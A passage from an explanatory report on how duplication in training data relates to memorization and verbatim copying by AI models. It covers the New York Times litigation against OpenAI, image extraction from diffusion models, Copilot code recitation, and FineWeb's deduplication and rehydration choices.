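The explanation also doesn't address the legal claim, because an article on a third-party site is still the Times's article. The Times and the other publishers in the case argue that OpenAI infringed their copyright by acquiring the text and training on it, regardless of what the model later produced. In July 2026 the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), accused OpenAI of publicly calling regurgitation a rare bug while continuing to delete records of ChatGPT's output.

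The parties also disagree about the exhibit itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs behind it. The prompts matter because continuing an article from one sentence is stronger evidence of memorization than continuing it from several paragraphs.

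### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

OpenAI's main evidence that copying is rare is a search of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles. Its brief against the publishers, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes how OpenAI repeated the figure in October. The rate is 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 830,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies.

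The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. For the books in the authors' case, OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, the longest of which was 122 words.

These rates measure how often users received copied text, which depends on how often they asked for it. Suppose users obtained one of the publishers' articles in 24 of the 20 million conversations. The rate would be the same whether they had tried in 30 conversations or a million, but the articles would be easy to extract in the first case and very hard in the second.

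The rates also reflect OpenAI's safeguards. The company trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it checks outputs against a list of passages that its own tests found easy to regurgitate. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact index for checking whether a passage is probably on the list without storing the full text. The low rate therefore describes ChatGPT as a product and doesn't show how much text the underlying models have memorized.

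Some evidence suggests that the filter is not the main reason for the low rate. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Experts on both sides later identified 68 alleged copies of news text in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The 108 million equals the two sets of logs combined. If it includes the older logs, adding them did not raise the rate, which is about one in 1.6 million. This comparison is rough because the experts used different methods.

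The publishers object to the sample of 20 million itself. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, replaced millions of the logs that the publishers had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. According to PPC Land, the court had not decided that request when the parties filed their September briefs. If the deleted conversations contained more copying than the others, the true rate would be higher than OpenAI's figure.

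The number of relevant outputs also depends on how relevance is defined. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that the publishers and their expert had expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample to contain relevant information. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, though "relevant" may have covered more than verbatim copies.

### Tests designed to find copied articles

Both sides also ran tests that did not depend on ordinary users' requests. The table gives the results as OpenAI reports them.

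| Who ran the test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 outputs, from prompts about 710 random articles | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts meant to induce copying of 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of the content of those articles |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, partly on models that the public can't use | Parts of less than 2.6% of their articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

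The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, so if the 2.5% rate in the last result applied to them, it would amount to about 150,000 articles. However, the experts recovered only a small part of each article, and a few sentences from a long report may be a stock phrase or a quotation that many newspapers printed.

An average over such a large archive also provides little evidence for or against OpenAI's original explanation. More than 95% of the Times articles date from before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds are from before 1981. Few articles from 1950 are likely to have been republished on other websites, so a model would be unlikely to memorize them. Other websites could copy the 2019 taxi investigation as soon as it appeared. If duplicates cause regurgitation, the average rate should be low, and a small group of widely copied articles should have much higher rates. The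 averages OpenAI reports can't show whether such a group exists.

The authors' expert ran a similar test on books. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest continuous passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. That is far less than Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Claude, Gemini and Grok. The authors' case covers OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, but not GPT-4.1 or any other company's models.

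### How many copies were in the training data?

The simplest test of OpenAI's explanation would be to count the copies of each article in the exhibit and compare the counts with those for articles of the same age and length that the model did not reproduce. If the reproduced articles typically had 100 copies and the others had two, the explanation would be very convincing. If both groups had about the same number, something else must have caused the copying.

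The public accounts of the September briefs give the number of different articles in the training data, but not the number of copies of each. PPC Land reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of these were in the training data.

To decide whether a work was in the data, the publishers use measures like those Broder and colleagues developed for AltaVista. The Times and the Daily News group count an article as copied if 80% of its three-word sequences, or shingles, appear in OpenAI's version (80% containment) and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis, which owns sites such as CNET and IGN, compares single words. It requires 95% containment for an exact match, or 80% containment and a Jaccard similarity above 50% for a revised version. These tests can show that the data contained at least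 one copy of an article, but counting the copies would require all the matches.

Based on the list of datasets, one article could have been included more than once. OpenAI built two collections, WebText and WebText2, from web pages and also used Common Crawl, so the same page could be in all three. It also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on that collection.

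OpenAI also says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. This would remove pages on the Times's own site but leave any copies on other sites, so those copies would make up a larger share of what the model learned from. That fits OpenAI's account of where the regurgitated articles came from.

The same problem occurs with books. OpenAI says it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, but did not use that source for the later models in the case. It trained those on Common Crawl and other public websites, and it acknowledges that at least some of the authors' books, or parts of them, are on those sites. Dropping a pirated collection does not remove a popular book from a corpus if the corpus includes other websites that have copied it.

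OpenAI may be able to provide the missing counts of copies. It told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. News Plaintiffs allege that this was untrue and that a company witness admitted it in April 2026, but the details of the testimony are redacted. The publishers have been examining the data under controlled conditions, so a count could still emerge if the case goes to trial.

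### When a model counts as a copy

American courts have so far focused on whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some uses of protected works without permission. In 2025 two judges in California held that training on books could be fair use. Both judges noted, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. One of those cases was Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta, and his novel *Sandman Slim* is among the books that the models had barely memorized.

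A separate question is whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting that work is straightforward. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but an unsatisfying one as policy. (Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including Meta, but was not working for any clients as of July 2026.)

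Under that approach, an author's claim against a model would depend partly on how many copies of the book other people had put on the web, although that number is not part of the legal test. Llama 3.1 70B could count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, which it can recite when given the first few words, but not of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a class action requires the members' claims to be similar.

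In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that a model can contain copies of protected works, in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. As Lemley and Cooper summarise it, the court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of the lyrics and that reproducing them in its output was infringement. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their work in January 2026. Also in November 2025, an English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images.

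Song lyrics are short, and many websites publish them in full, so they are more likely than most protected texts to have enough copies for a model to memorize them. That may be why simple prompts were enough to obtain them in the GEMA case. The infringement finding does not depend on the reason for the memorization, however. If a model contains and reproduces the lyrics, copies on other websites explain the memorization but do not show that it was lawful.

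Removing duplicates makes works harder to extract, so it could reduce a developer's legal risk under both the German ruling and the functional approach. It would not settle whether the developer was allowed to copy the works for training. That is the main question before Judge Sidney Stein in the New York cases, and he had not ruled on it when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described the dispute in November.

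## DALL·E 2 and GitHub Copilot: two makers look for the cause of copied output

A company that trains a model can search the training data for the source of a suspicious output, which outsiders usually can't do. Two companies did this before newspapers and authors sued OpenAI. In 2021 GitHub, which hosts software projects, looked for copied code in the suggestions of Copilot, its programming assistant. In 2022 OpenAI looked for copied images in the output of the models that preceded DALL·E 2, its image generator. Both companies found that the copied output mostly matched material that appeared many times in the training data, but only OpenAI removed the duplicates and retrained.

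### OpenAI's search for copied images

DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model. In training, the software adds random noise to an image and adjusts the model to predict that noise, using the image's caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If the model has memorized an image, prompting it with that image's caption may produce a near-copy.

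OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff looked for such copies. They prompted the model with 50,000 captions from the training data and ranked the generated images by their similarity to each caption's original image. They then inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, so less than 1% of the prompts had produced one.

Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, and all of them had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might contain the same clock drawn at one o'clock, two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. The images' simplicity could explain the copying, because a simple drawing contains little information to memorize, but so could the near-duplicates. OpenAI thought the near-duplicates mattered more, and it could test that by removing them.

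### How image similarity differs from shared shingles

Software can find duplicate text by sorting shingles, which are short runs of words, and looking for exact matches between documents. Images have no equivalent of words. Saving a picture as a compressed JPEG slightly changes most of its pixels, so two copies can look the same but share few pixel values. Software therefore has to measure how different two images are and count them as copies if the difference is small enough.

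The simplest measure compares the images pixel by pixel. If each image consists of d numbers, the distance between images a and b is

distance(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15. For comparison, they report that heavy JPEG compression produces an average distance of 0.02.

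Different pictures can have a small pixel distance if they have large plain areas, such as blue skies. To avoid this when comparing generated images with each other, the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and took the largest distance between matching tiles. If two images are identical in 15 tiles and have a distance of 0.4 in the last, their overall distance is 0.1, but their tiled distance is 0.4.

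Software can also compare images by their embeddings, as it does with documents. Compression and small shifts affect embedding similarity less than pixel distance, but two different photographs of the same kind of product may also have similar embeddings. Unlike a Jaccard similarity, an embedding similarity of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a share of matching parts, so someone has to look at examples to set the threshold.

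### The retrained model

OpenAI used a neural network to find groups of similar images and kept one image from each group. Checking every pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so staff first divided the images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this would cut the work by a factor of about 1,000. In a test on a small part of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those whose two images were in different clusters.

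Staff then repeated the clustering on different random samples, which moved the cluster boundaries. As with the bands in MinHash, this gave each pair several chances to match. Using five clusterings, they found 97% of the duplicate pairs. If the misses had been independent, they would have found more than 99.99%, so some pairs must have been hard to catch in every clustering.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the images. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, because the clock drawings, for instance, might help it learn to show different times. It trained two models with the same settings, one on all the data and one on the deduplicated data, and human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated data.

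The model trained on deduplicated data produced no copies when staff repeated the test with 50,000 prompts. They also compared each generated image with the whole training set, in case the model had copied an image with a different caption, and again found no copies.

This is good evidence that near-duplicates caused the copying, because OpenAI changed the data and kept the training settings the same. It found no copies with 50,000 prompts taken from the training data without selecting for duplicates, so the true rate for such prompts was probably below about 1 in 17,000. However, the retest seems to have used only one image per prompt. A caption that leads to a copy in 2% of attempts would go undetected 98% of the time. The training data also contained hundreds of millions of captions, so even a very low rate could leave many images the model can reproduce.

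### Searching among the most duplicated images

Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. A diffusion model normally produces a different picture each time, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then compared these near-identical pictures with the training images.

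They also tested Imagen, a larger model from Google, and tried to extract unusual images from both models. They defined an image as unusual if its embedding was far from those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours.

| Model | Images the researchers tried to extract | Images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 107 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
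| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

(The 107 consists of 94 that met the distance threshold and 13 that the researchers identified by eye.)

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies in the training data. Yet the model reproduced only about 0.03% of the most duplicated images, so duplication alone was far from enough to cause copying. Images also didn't have to be simple to be copied, since 58% of the extracted images were photographs of a recognisable person.

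The three unusual images from Imagen had no duplicates in its training data. Carlini and colleagues think Imagen memorized more because it was larger and trained for longer on fewer images. An image with one copy in the data may still be used many times in training, so these results don't show that a diffusion model can memorize an image after training on it only once.

Repeated passes may also explain a result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. Carlini and colleagues extracted 1,280 of the pictures from models trained on the collection. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, they still extracted 986. Deduplication reduced copying by only 23%, far less than in OpenAI's test. They expect deduplication to work better on large collections, where they saw a much stronger link between duplicates and extraction.

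The researchers who tested Stable Diffusion looked for copying mainly among duplicated images, so their search can't show how much of the model's copying comes from duplicates, as they acknowledge. OpenAI's search was less affected by this problem, but it also started from captions in the training data.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a search for memorized images that needs neither captions nor training data. The researchers repeatedly added noise to a picture and let Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it. Most pictures kept changing, but some returned almost unchanged for thousands of cycles. One run settled on a room with a yellow chair and later on another with a white couch. Both were backgrounds that online shops use to display different artworks, and earlier researchers had traced them to duplicated training images.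 The search therefore found duplicated images even though it didn't select for them. But the method finds the images a model returns to most reliably, so it may miss images the model has memorized less strongly.

### Shop templates that survive deduplication

Shop pictures are a problem for deduplication because each version shows a different product or pattern on the same background. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls copies of these backgrounds template verbatims. Webster compared the first version of Stable Diffusion with the second, whose makers had removed near-duplicates. The number of exact copies fell from 71 to 4, but the number of template copies fell only from 45 to 21. (The paper's text puts the exact copies in the second version at zero.)

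Webster found few near-duplicates of template pictures when comparing whole images, but there were probably many if the part that varies is ignored. Text templates in which only the town's name changes pose a similar problem. OpenAI's deduplication may have handled template pictures better, since it counted images of the same clock at different times as near-duplicates, whereas the makers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a perceptual hash, a short summary of an image's appearance. Webster's comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplication, because the two versions also differed in other ways and the search used the first version's responses to choose which captions to try.

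Among highly duplicated images, those that Stable Diffusion copied exactly were more likely to have the same caption on every copy. A caption that never changes gives the model a consistent cue for the image, much as an unchanging opening does for a passage of text.

Users can trigger template copies by accident. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, such as "unisex T-shirt", and added simple descriptions such as "floral". Of these phrases, 43 led Stable Diffusion 1.4 to reproduce at least one template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in total. Some templates included the face of a real person who had modelled the clothes. Newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, showed weaker traces of the same templates. The researchers didn't need access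 to the training data. However, they chose shopping sites because they expected repeated images there, so their results don't show how often other kinds of images are copied.

### Images inserted in known numbers

The Hubble team measured the effect of copies by inserting text at random, and a similar experiment could measure it for images. The closest attempt so far is *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave every training image a grey border of random brightness, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on these images, and then had the model fill in the missing borders. Because the brightness was unrelated to the picture, a model could reproduce it reliably only by memorizing it.

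At the strictest setting, the share of images that counted as memorized rose from 10% with two copies to 36% with five. But each copy had a border of a different brightness, and the model got ten attempts to match any of them. A random guess had about a 1% chance of matching a given border, so the chance of at least one match with k copies was about

1 − (1 − 0.01k)¹⁰

This gives 18% for two copies and 40% for five, so guessing alone could explain the increase. In another experiment, Kriplani and colleagues gave all copies of an image the same border. At a looser setting, where a single guess would succeed about 20% of the time, the model matched 18% of images with 10 copies and 30% of those with 100, which is at most a weak trend.

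*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) provides clearer evidence that duplication affects memorization. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images duplicated memorized those images but still produced new ones based on the rest. Neither experiment shows how many copies of an image it takes for a large model to memorize it.

### Recited code in Copilot

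GitHub (2021) published a study in which its engineer Albert Ziegler examined the suggestions Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees. Ziegler searched 453,780 Python suggestions for sequences of at least 60 "words" that also occurred in the training data. Punctuation marks counted as words, but spaces and line breaks didn't, so 60 words came to about six lines of code. Code the user had already typed could count towards the 60 words.

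The search flagged 473 suggestions. Ziegler removed 288 because they closely resembled other flagged cases. Another 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that most programmers would write the same way. He counted the remaining 41 as recitations, about one in 11,000 suggestions. On average, a developer who used Copilot for Python would get one recitation every ten weeks.

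All 41 passages occurred in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 occurred in more than 100. One was the GNU General Public License, which Copilot suggested for an empty file after seeing it more than 700,000 times in training. Copilot mostly recited code near the start of a file, when it had little context. Copied suggestions became rarer as a file grew and its contents became more distinctive.

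Because Ziegler's sample came from ordinary work, the search didn't start from duplicated code. But few developers happen to type the opening of a rare file, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone could extract rare code on purpose. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models had memorized some unique snippets as well as widely copied licences.

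The study also lacks a comparison with code that Copilot didn't recite, and duplicates are extremely common on GitHub. Lopes and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, examined 4.5 million projects in four groups of programming languages, leaving out forks, which are copies of whole projects. They found only 85 million distinct files. The counts in Lopes's slides, *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, add up to 430 million files, so about 80% were surplus copies. (A summary of the study gives the total as 482 million, probably a misprint for 428 million.)

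These figures average about five copies per distinct file. Most of the recited passages were in more than 100 files, which suggests that Copilot was more likely to recite widely copied code. A proper test would compare the recited passages with others of similar length and type. Duplicates can also make a code model look better than it is. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, found that duplicates sometimes inflated reported results by up to 100%.

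GitHub planned to tell users when a suggestion matched the training data and where the code came from, so that they could credit the source or reject the suggestion. Unlike OpenAI, it did not experiment by removing the duplicates and retraining the model, so its evidence that copies caused the recitation remains a correlation.

### Copied logic in different words

A filter that looks for matching text misses code that does the same thing but looks different. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of copying by comparing Olmo 3 before and after it trained on a particular collection of code. They gave both versions of the model the start of a function, a self-contained piece of a program, and had them write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original function and each model's function on about ten sets of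 inputs. Two functions counted as equivalent if at least 80% of their results matched.

For 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the collection and programming language, the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the function's behaviour without closely copying its text, while the earlier version didn't reproduce the behaviour. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities, and the model wrote the same logic with a completely different structure.

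The researchers also counted duplicates of the Python functions in the training data. Here, semantic duplicates are functions with similar embeddings but different wording.

| What the model reproduced | Average number of textual near-duplicates | Average number of semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Only the behaviour | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

Copied text was associated mainly with textual near-duplicates, and copied behaviour with semantic duplicates. Meeus and colleagues conclude that developers probably need to remove both kinds. But their counts of duplicates include functions that the earlier version could also write. Some of these functions may have many semantic duplicates because programmers often solve the same problem in the same way. If so, a capable model could write them without having memorized any of the duplicates.

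## FineWeb: what is lost when duplicates are removed

Removing duplicates reduces copying, but developers choose training data mainly for how well the resulting model performs, and removing every duplicate does not always produce the best model. The best-known evidence comes from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, report that thorough deduplication hardly improved their models, while a less thorough version worked much better. Some developers now use the number of copies of a page on the web to decide whether to repeat it in their training data.

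### Ninety-six snapshots of the web

FineWeb combines 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. After basic filtering, the snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens, including many pages that the crawler had fetched repeatedly. Penedo and colleagues searched for near-duplicates with MinHash, using five-word shingles and 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. With these settings, two pages have a 56% chance of matching at a Jaccard similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The 9,000 hash functions that the C4 researchers used give a sharper cut-off but require much more computation. FineWeb also skipped the final check of each pair's actual similarity, so it would usually catch the earlier example of a 450-word page with ten scattered changes, which the C4 settings would miss.

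The team first deduplicated the whole collection, working from the newest snapshot back to the oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight standard tests. These models did little better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than models trained on an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how both near-duplicates and exact repeated passages were removed from that corpus.

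Next, the team deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, in which a page could still appear up to 96 times, once per snapshot. Models trained on this version matched those trained on RefinedWeb. The team then tried four milder ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each repeated line, but all four made the models worse.

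These comparisons provide little evidence of how the remaining copies would affect a full training run. A sample of 350 billion tokens is only 1.75% of 20 trillion, so a page with 96 copies would appear in it fewer than two times on average, while a model trained on the whole corpus would process all 96. Penedo and colleagues make a similar point with a simulation of 100 identical snapshots. In a sample of a billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, although the full collection contained 100 copies of each.

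### The test on one old snapshot

The team examined a snapshot from late 2013 to find out why thorough deduplication had helped so little. Deduplication against the later snapshots had removed about 460 billion of its tokens and kept about 31 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text on its own, which reduced it to 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on the result and another on the text originally kept.

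The model trained on the removed text did better. The researchers looked at the pages and found that the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting.

A copy of each good page remained in a later snapshot, but good pages now made up a smaller share of the corpus. Suppose ten snapshots each contain the same 100 good pages and a different set of 100 junk pages. Together they hold 1,000 good pages and 1,000 junk pages, so half the pages are good. Deduplicating across all ten leaves 100 good pages and 1,000 junk pages, so only about 9% are good. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves the share at half.

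*LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, points out that good pages often recur because users repost them. But templates recur too, so a high count alone doesn't mean a page is good. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate pages, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

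The 2013 snapshot is an extreme case, because the team had compared it with nearly all the others. With fewer snapshots, the loss may be small. *FLUX* (2026) describes a corpus from two Common Crawl snapshots, deduplicated across both. A model with about a billion parameters scored higher when trained on 20 billion tokens of this corpus than on the same amount of FineWeb, but the two corpora also differed in their filters. Since a page could appear in at most two snapshots, deduplication could at most halve that page's share of the corpus.

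### Cluster size as a sign of quality

A developer can also remove duplicates but record how many there were. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) did this in *FineWeb2* for a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages other than English. They deduplicated each language across all 96 snapshots, kept one page from each cluster of duplicates and stored the cluster's size with it. They then repeated some pages, a step they call rehydration.

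To choose how many times to repeat a page, the team used its quality filters, which remove pages for faults such as too many repeated words. For each size of duplicate cluster, the team calculated the share of pages that the filters removed. In French, this share was above average for pages with no duplicates and for pages with the most duplicates, and lower for pages in between. Most of the other languages the team checked showed the same pattern.

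The cluster size with the lowest removal rate received a weight of 10, meaning that its pages appear ten times in the corpus. Every cluster size with a removal rate above the overall rate received a weight of 1. The team interpolated between these two points. If g is the overall removal rate, f the rate for a given cluster size and f_min the lowest rate, a straight-line interpolation gives

weight = 1 + 9 × (g − f) / (g − f_min)

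This table uses made-up removal rates, with an overall rate of 60%.

| Cluster size | Share of pages the filters remove | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 |
| 5 | 40% | 10 |
| 20 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Over 1,000 | 80% | 1 |

In this example, a page with five copies on the web ends up with ten in the corpus, while a page with thousands of copies ends up with one.

The filters are only a rough guide to quality, but when the team trained models on pages from different ranges of cluster size, the results closely matched the removal rates. Rehydration generally improved the 1.46-billion-parameter models they trained for nine languages, even in languages where deduplication had made little difference.

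Other developers use different weights. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, gives a weight of 3 to pages with 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 to those with up to 100, 8 to those with up to 1,000 and 10 to those with more. The most copied pages are therefore repeated most. Penedo and colleagues criticise this because they found such pages to be of lower quality. The K2-V2 team also found that its clusters of 1,000 or more usually consisted of disclaimers, terms and conditions and other templates. The damage is probably small, because web pages with more than 1,000 duplicates made up only about 0.01% of the training mix. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters higher weights but caps the weights of very large ones, which it treats as likely spam or boilerplate.

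### The cost of repetition

In FineWeb2, the repeated pages were better than the pages they replaced. To measure the harm from repetition itself, researchers repeat randomly chosen text, so that the repeated text is no better than the rest.

For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on 100 billion tokens each, of which typically 90% appeared once and the other 10% were repeats of a smaller set. A few repeats of a large set or very many repeats of a tiny one did little harm, but intermediate numbers of repeats did severe damage. When the team repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed almost as badly as one with 340 million.

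Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range, the model can memorize the repeated text, but doing so uses much of its capacity. The damage peaked when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which fits that explanation.

Repetition also made the models worse at copying text from their own prompts, which is a different ability from reciting training data. The researchers tested this by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. With only 3% of the training tokens repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models did as badly as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the harm was equivalent to at most a 15% cut in size. Repetition also damaged induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

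In June 2026, Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with training lengths scaled to each model's size. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at about 155 repeats, where it matched a run without repeats that used 67% as much computing power. The smallest, with 34 million parameters, did worst at about 1,400 repeats, where it matched a run without repeats that used 81% as much.

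These figures come from a curve that the team fitted to the models trained without repeats:

L = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^−0.317

Here L is the loss on held-out text and C is the number of calculations used in training. For each model trained with repeats, the researchers worked out the C at which the curve reaches the same loss. The curve is so flat here that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in C. The worst number of repeats raised the 344-million-parameter model's loss by only about 3%. The curve is based on six models, so the 67% is less certain than the finding that a middling number of repeats does the most harm.

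Ten repeats, the maximum in FineWeb2, is far below 155. But the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If that trend continued, the number would reach ten for models of about 6 billion parameters and fall below one, which is impossible, at about 60 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against exact predictions from the trend for very large models. Still, repetition weights that helped a model with 1.46 billion parameters may not suit one with 70 billion.

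Repeating an entire corpus a few times is less harmful. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that about four passes did almost no harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the penalty rises faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora. The model still learns something from repeated tokens, but the harm from overfitting grows alongside the benefit. Kazdan and colleagues found that many pages overlap in meaning even in a corpus without near-copies, so such a corpus has some of this problem too.

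These results don't contradict FineWeb2's, because the experiments with random text leave out the gain from choosing better pages. Repeating good pages a few times can do more good than harm, but there is no similar reason to leave hundreds of copies of ordinary pages in a corpus.

### What repeated pages mean for memorization

The FineWeb and FineWeb2 teams compared their corpora by the test scores of models trained on them, so their results don't show how much more a model memorizes when its developer keeps or restores copies. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), most developers had repeated selected sources only two to six times, largely because they worried about memorization and the damage that repeats do to quality.

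Rehydration reduces the copies of the most duplicated text from thousands to ten or fewer, which should prevent much of the copying seen in the C4 models. But it can increase the number of copies of moderately duplicated pages, and it makes those copies identical, because the software repeats one page from the cluster instead of keeping the slightly different versions. The experiments with copyright traps suggest that identical copies lead to more verbatim memorization than the same number of altered ones.

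The size of the corpus, however, should make recitation less likely. K2-V2's main web collection contains 3.5 trillion words, so ten copies of a page are more than 50 times rarer there than the 16 copies in 100 billion tokens at which the larger Hubble model began to reproduce passages exactly. If relative frequency is what matters, ten copies of an ordinary page are unlikely to make a model recite it. But K2-V2 is about nine times larger than that Hubble model, and larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage.

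The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *Apertus*, the Swiss models trained mostly on text from FineWeb, FineWeb2 and related collections. They showed no real memorization of book passages inserted up to 128 times, but their developers had used the Goldfish loss to prevent it. This loss ignores about one token in 50, so the model isn't trained to predict those tokens. A hash of the 50 tokens before each token determines whether it is ignored, so exact copies of a passage leave out the same tokens every time. To reproduce the passage, the model would have to predict those tokens without having been trained to predict them in any copy.

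Xu and colleagues compared the Goldfish loss with ordinary training. After training on 128 copies of each book excerpt, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters reproduced most excerpts almost completely, scoring above 0.95 out of 1. Models trained with the Goldfish loss always scored below 0.4 and did about as well on standard tests. A developer can therefore keep duplicates in the training data and still prevent much of the memorized text from being reproduced.

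The method is probably weaker against altered copies. Changing one word changes the hashes for the next 50 tokens, so the model may train on tokens in one version that it skipped in another. We also can't infer from the Apertus result how the copies in FineWeb would affect a model trained in the ordinary way. That would require training the same model with and without rehydration, then running extraction tests on pages from clusters of different sizes.

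### What developers disclose

Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat how they prepare training data as a trade secret. OpenAI has described its deduplication in general terms in the copyright cases, but the makers of open models publish much more detail.

*K2-V2* gives one of the fullest recent accounts of deduplication. The team started with 48.8 billion documents from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and other sources. Removing exact duplicates left 40.2 billion. They then used MinHash to find near-duplicates across the whole collection and kept one document per cluster, preferring curated sources to web pages and newer versions to older ones. The report gives control over repetition as the main reason for removing duplicates, ahead of reducing memorization. With only one copy of each document, the developers can decide how often to repeat it.

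The same team also added copies of its own. It included its code collection in three forms: unchanged, rearranged for fill-in-the-middle training, and with each project's files joined in order. It also added second versions of its best web pages, with questions and answers at the end. A count based on the original web pages would miss these extra copies.

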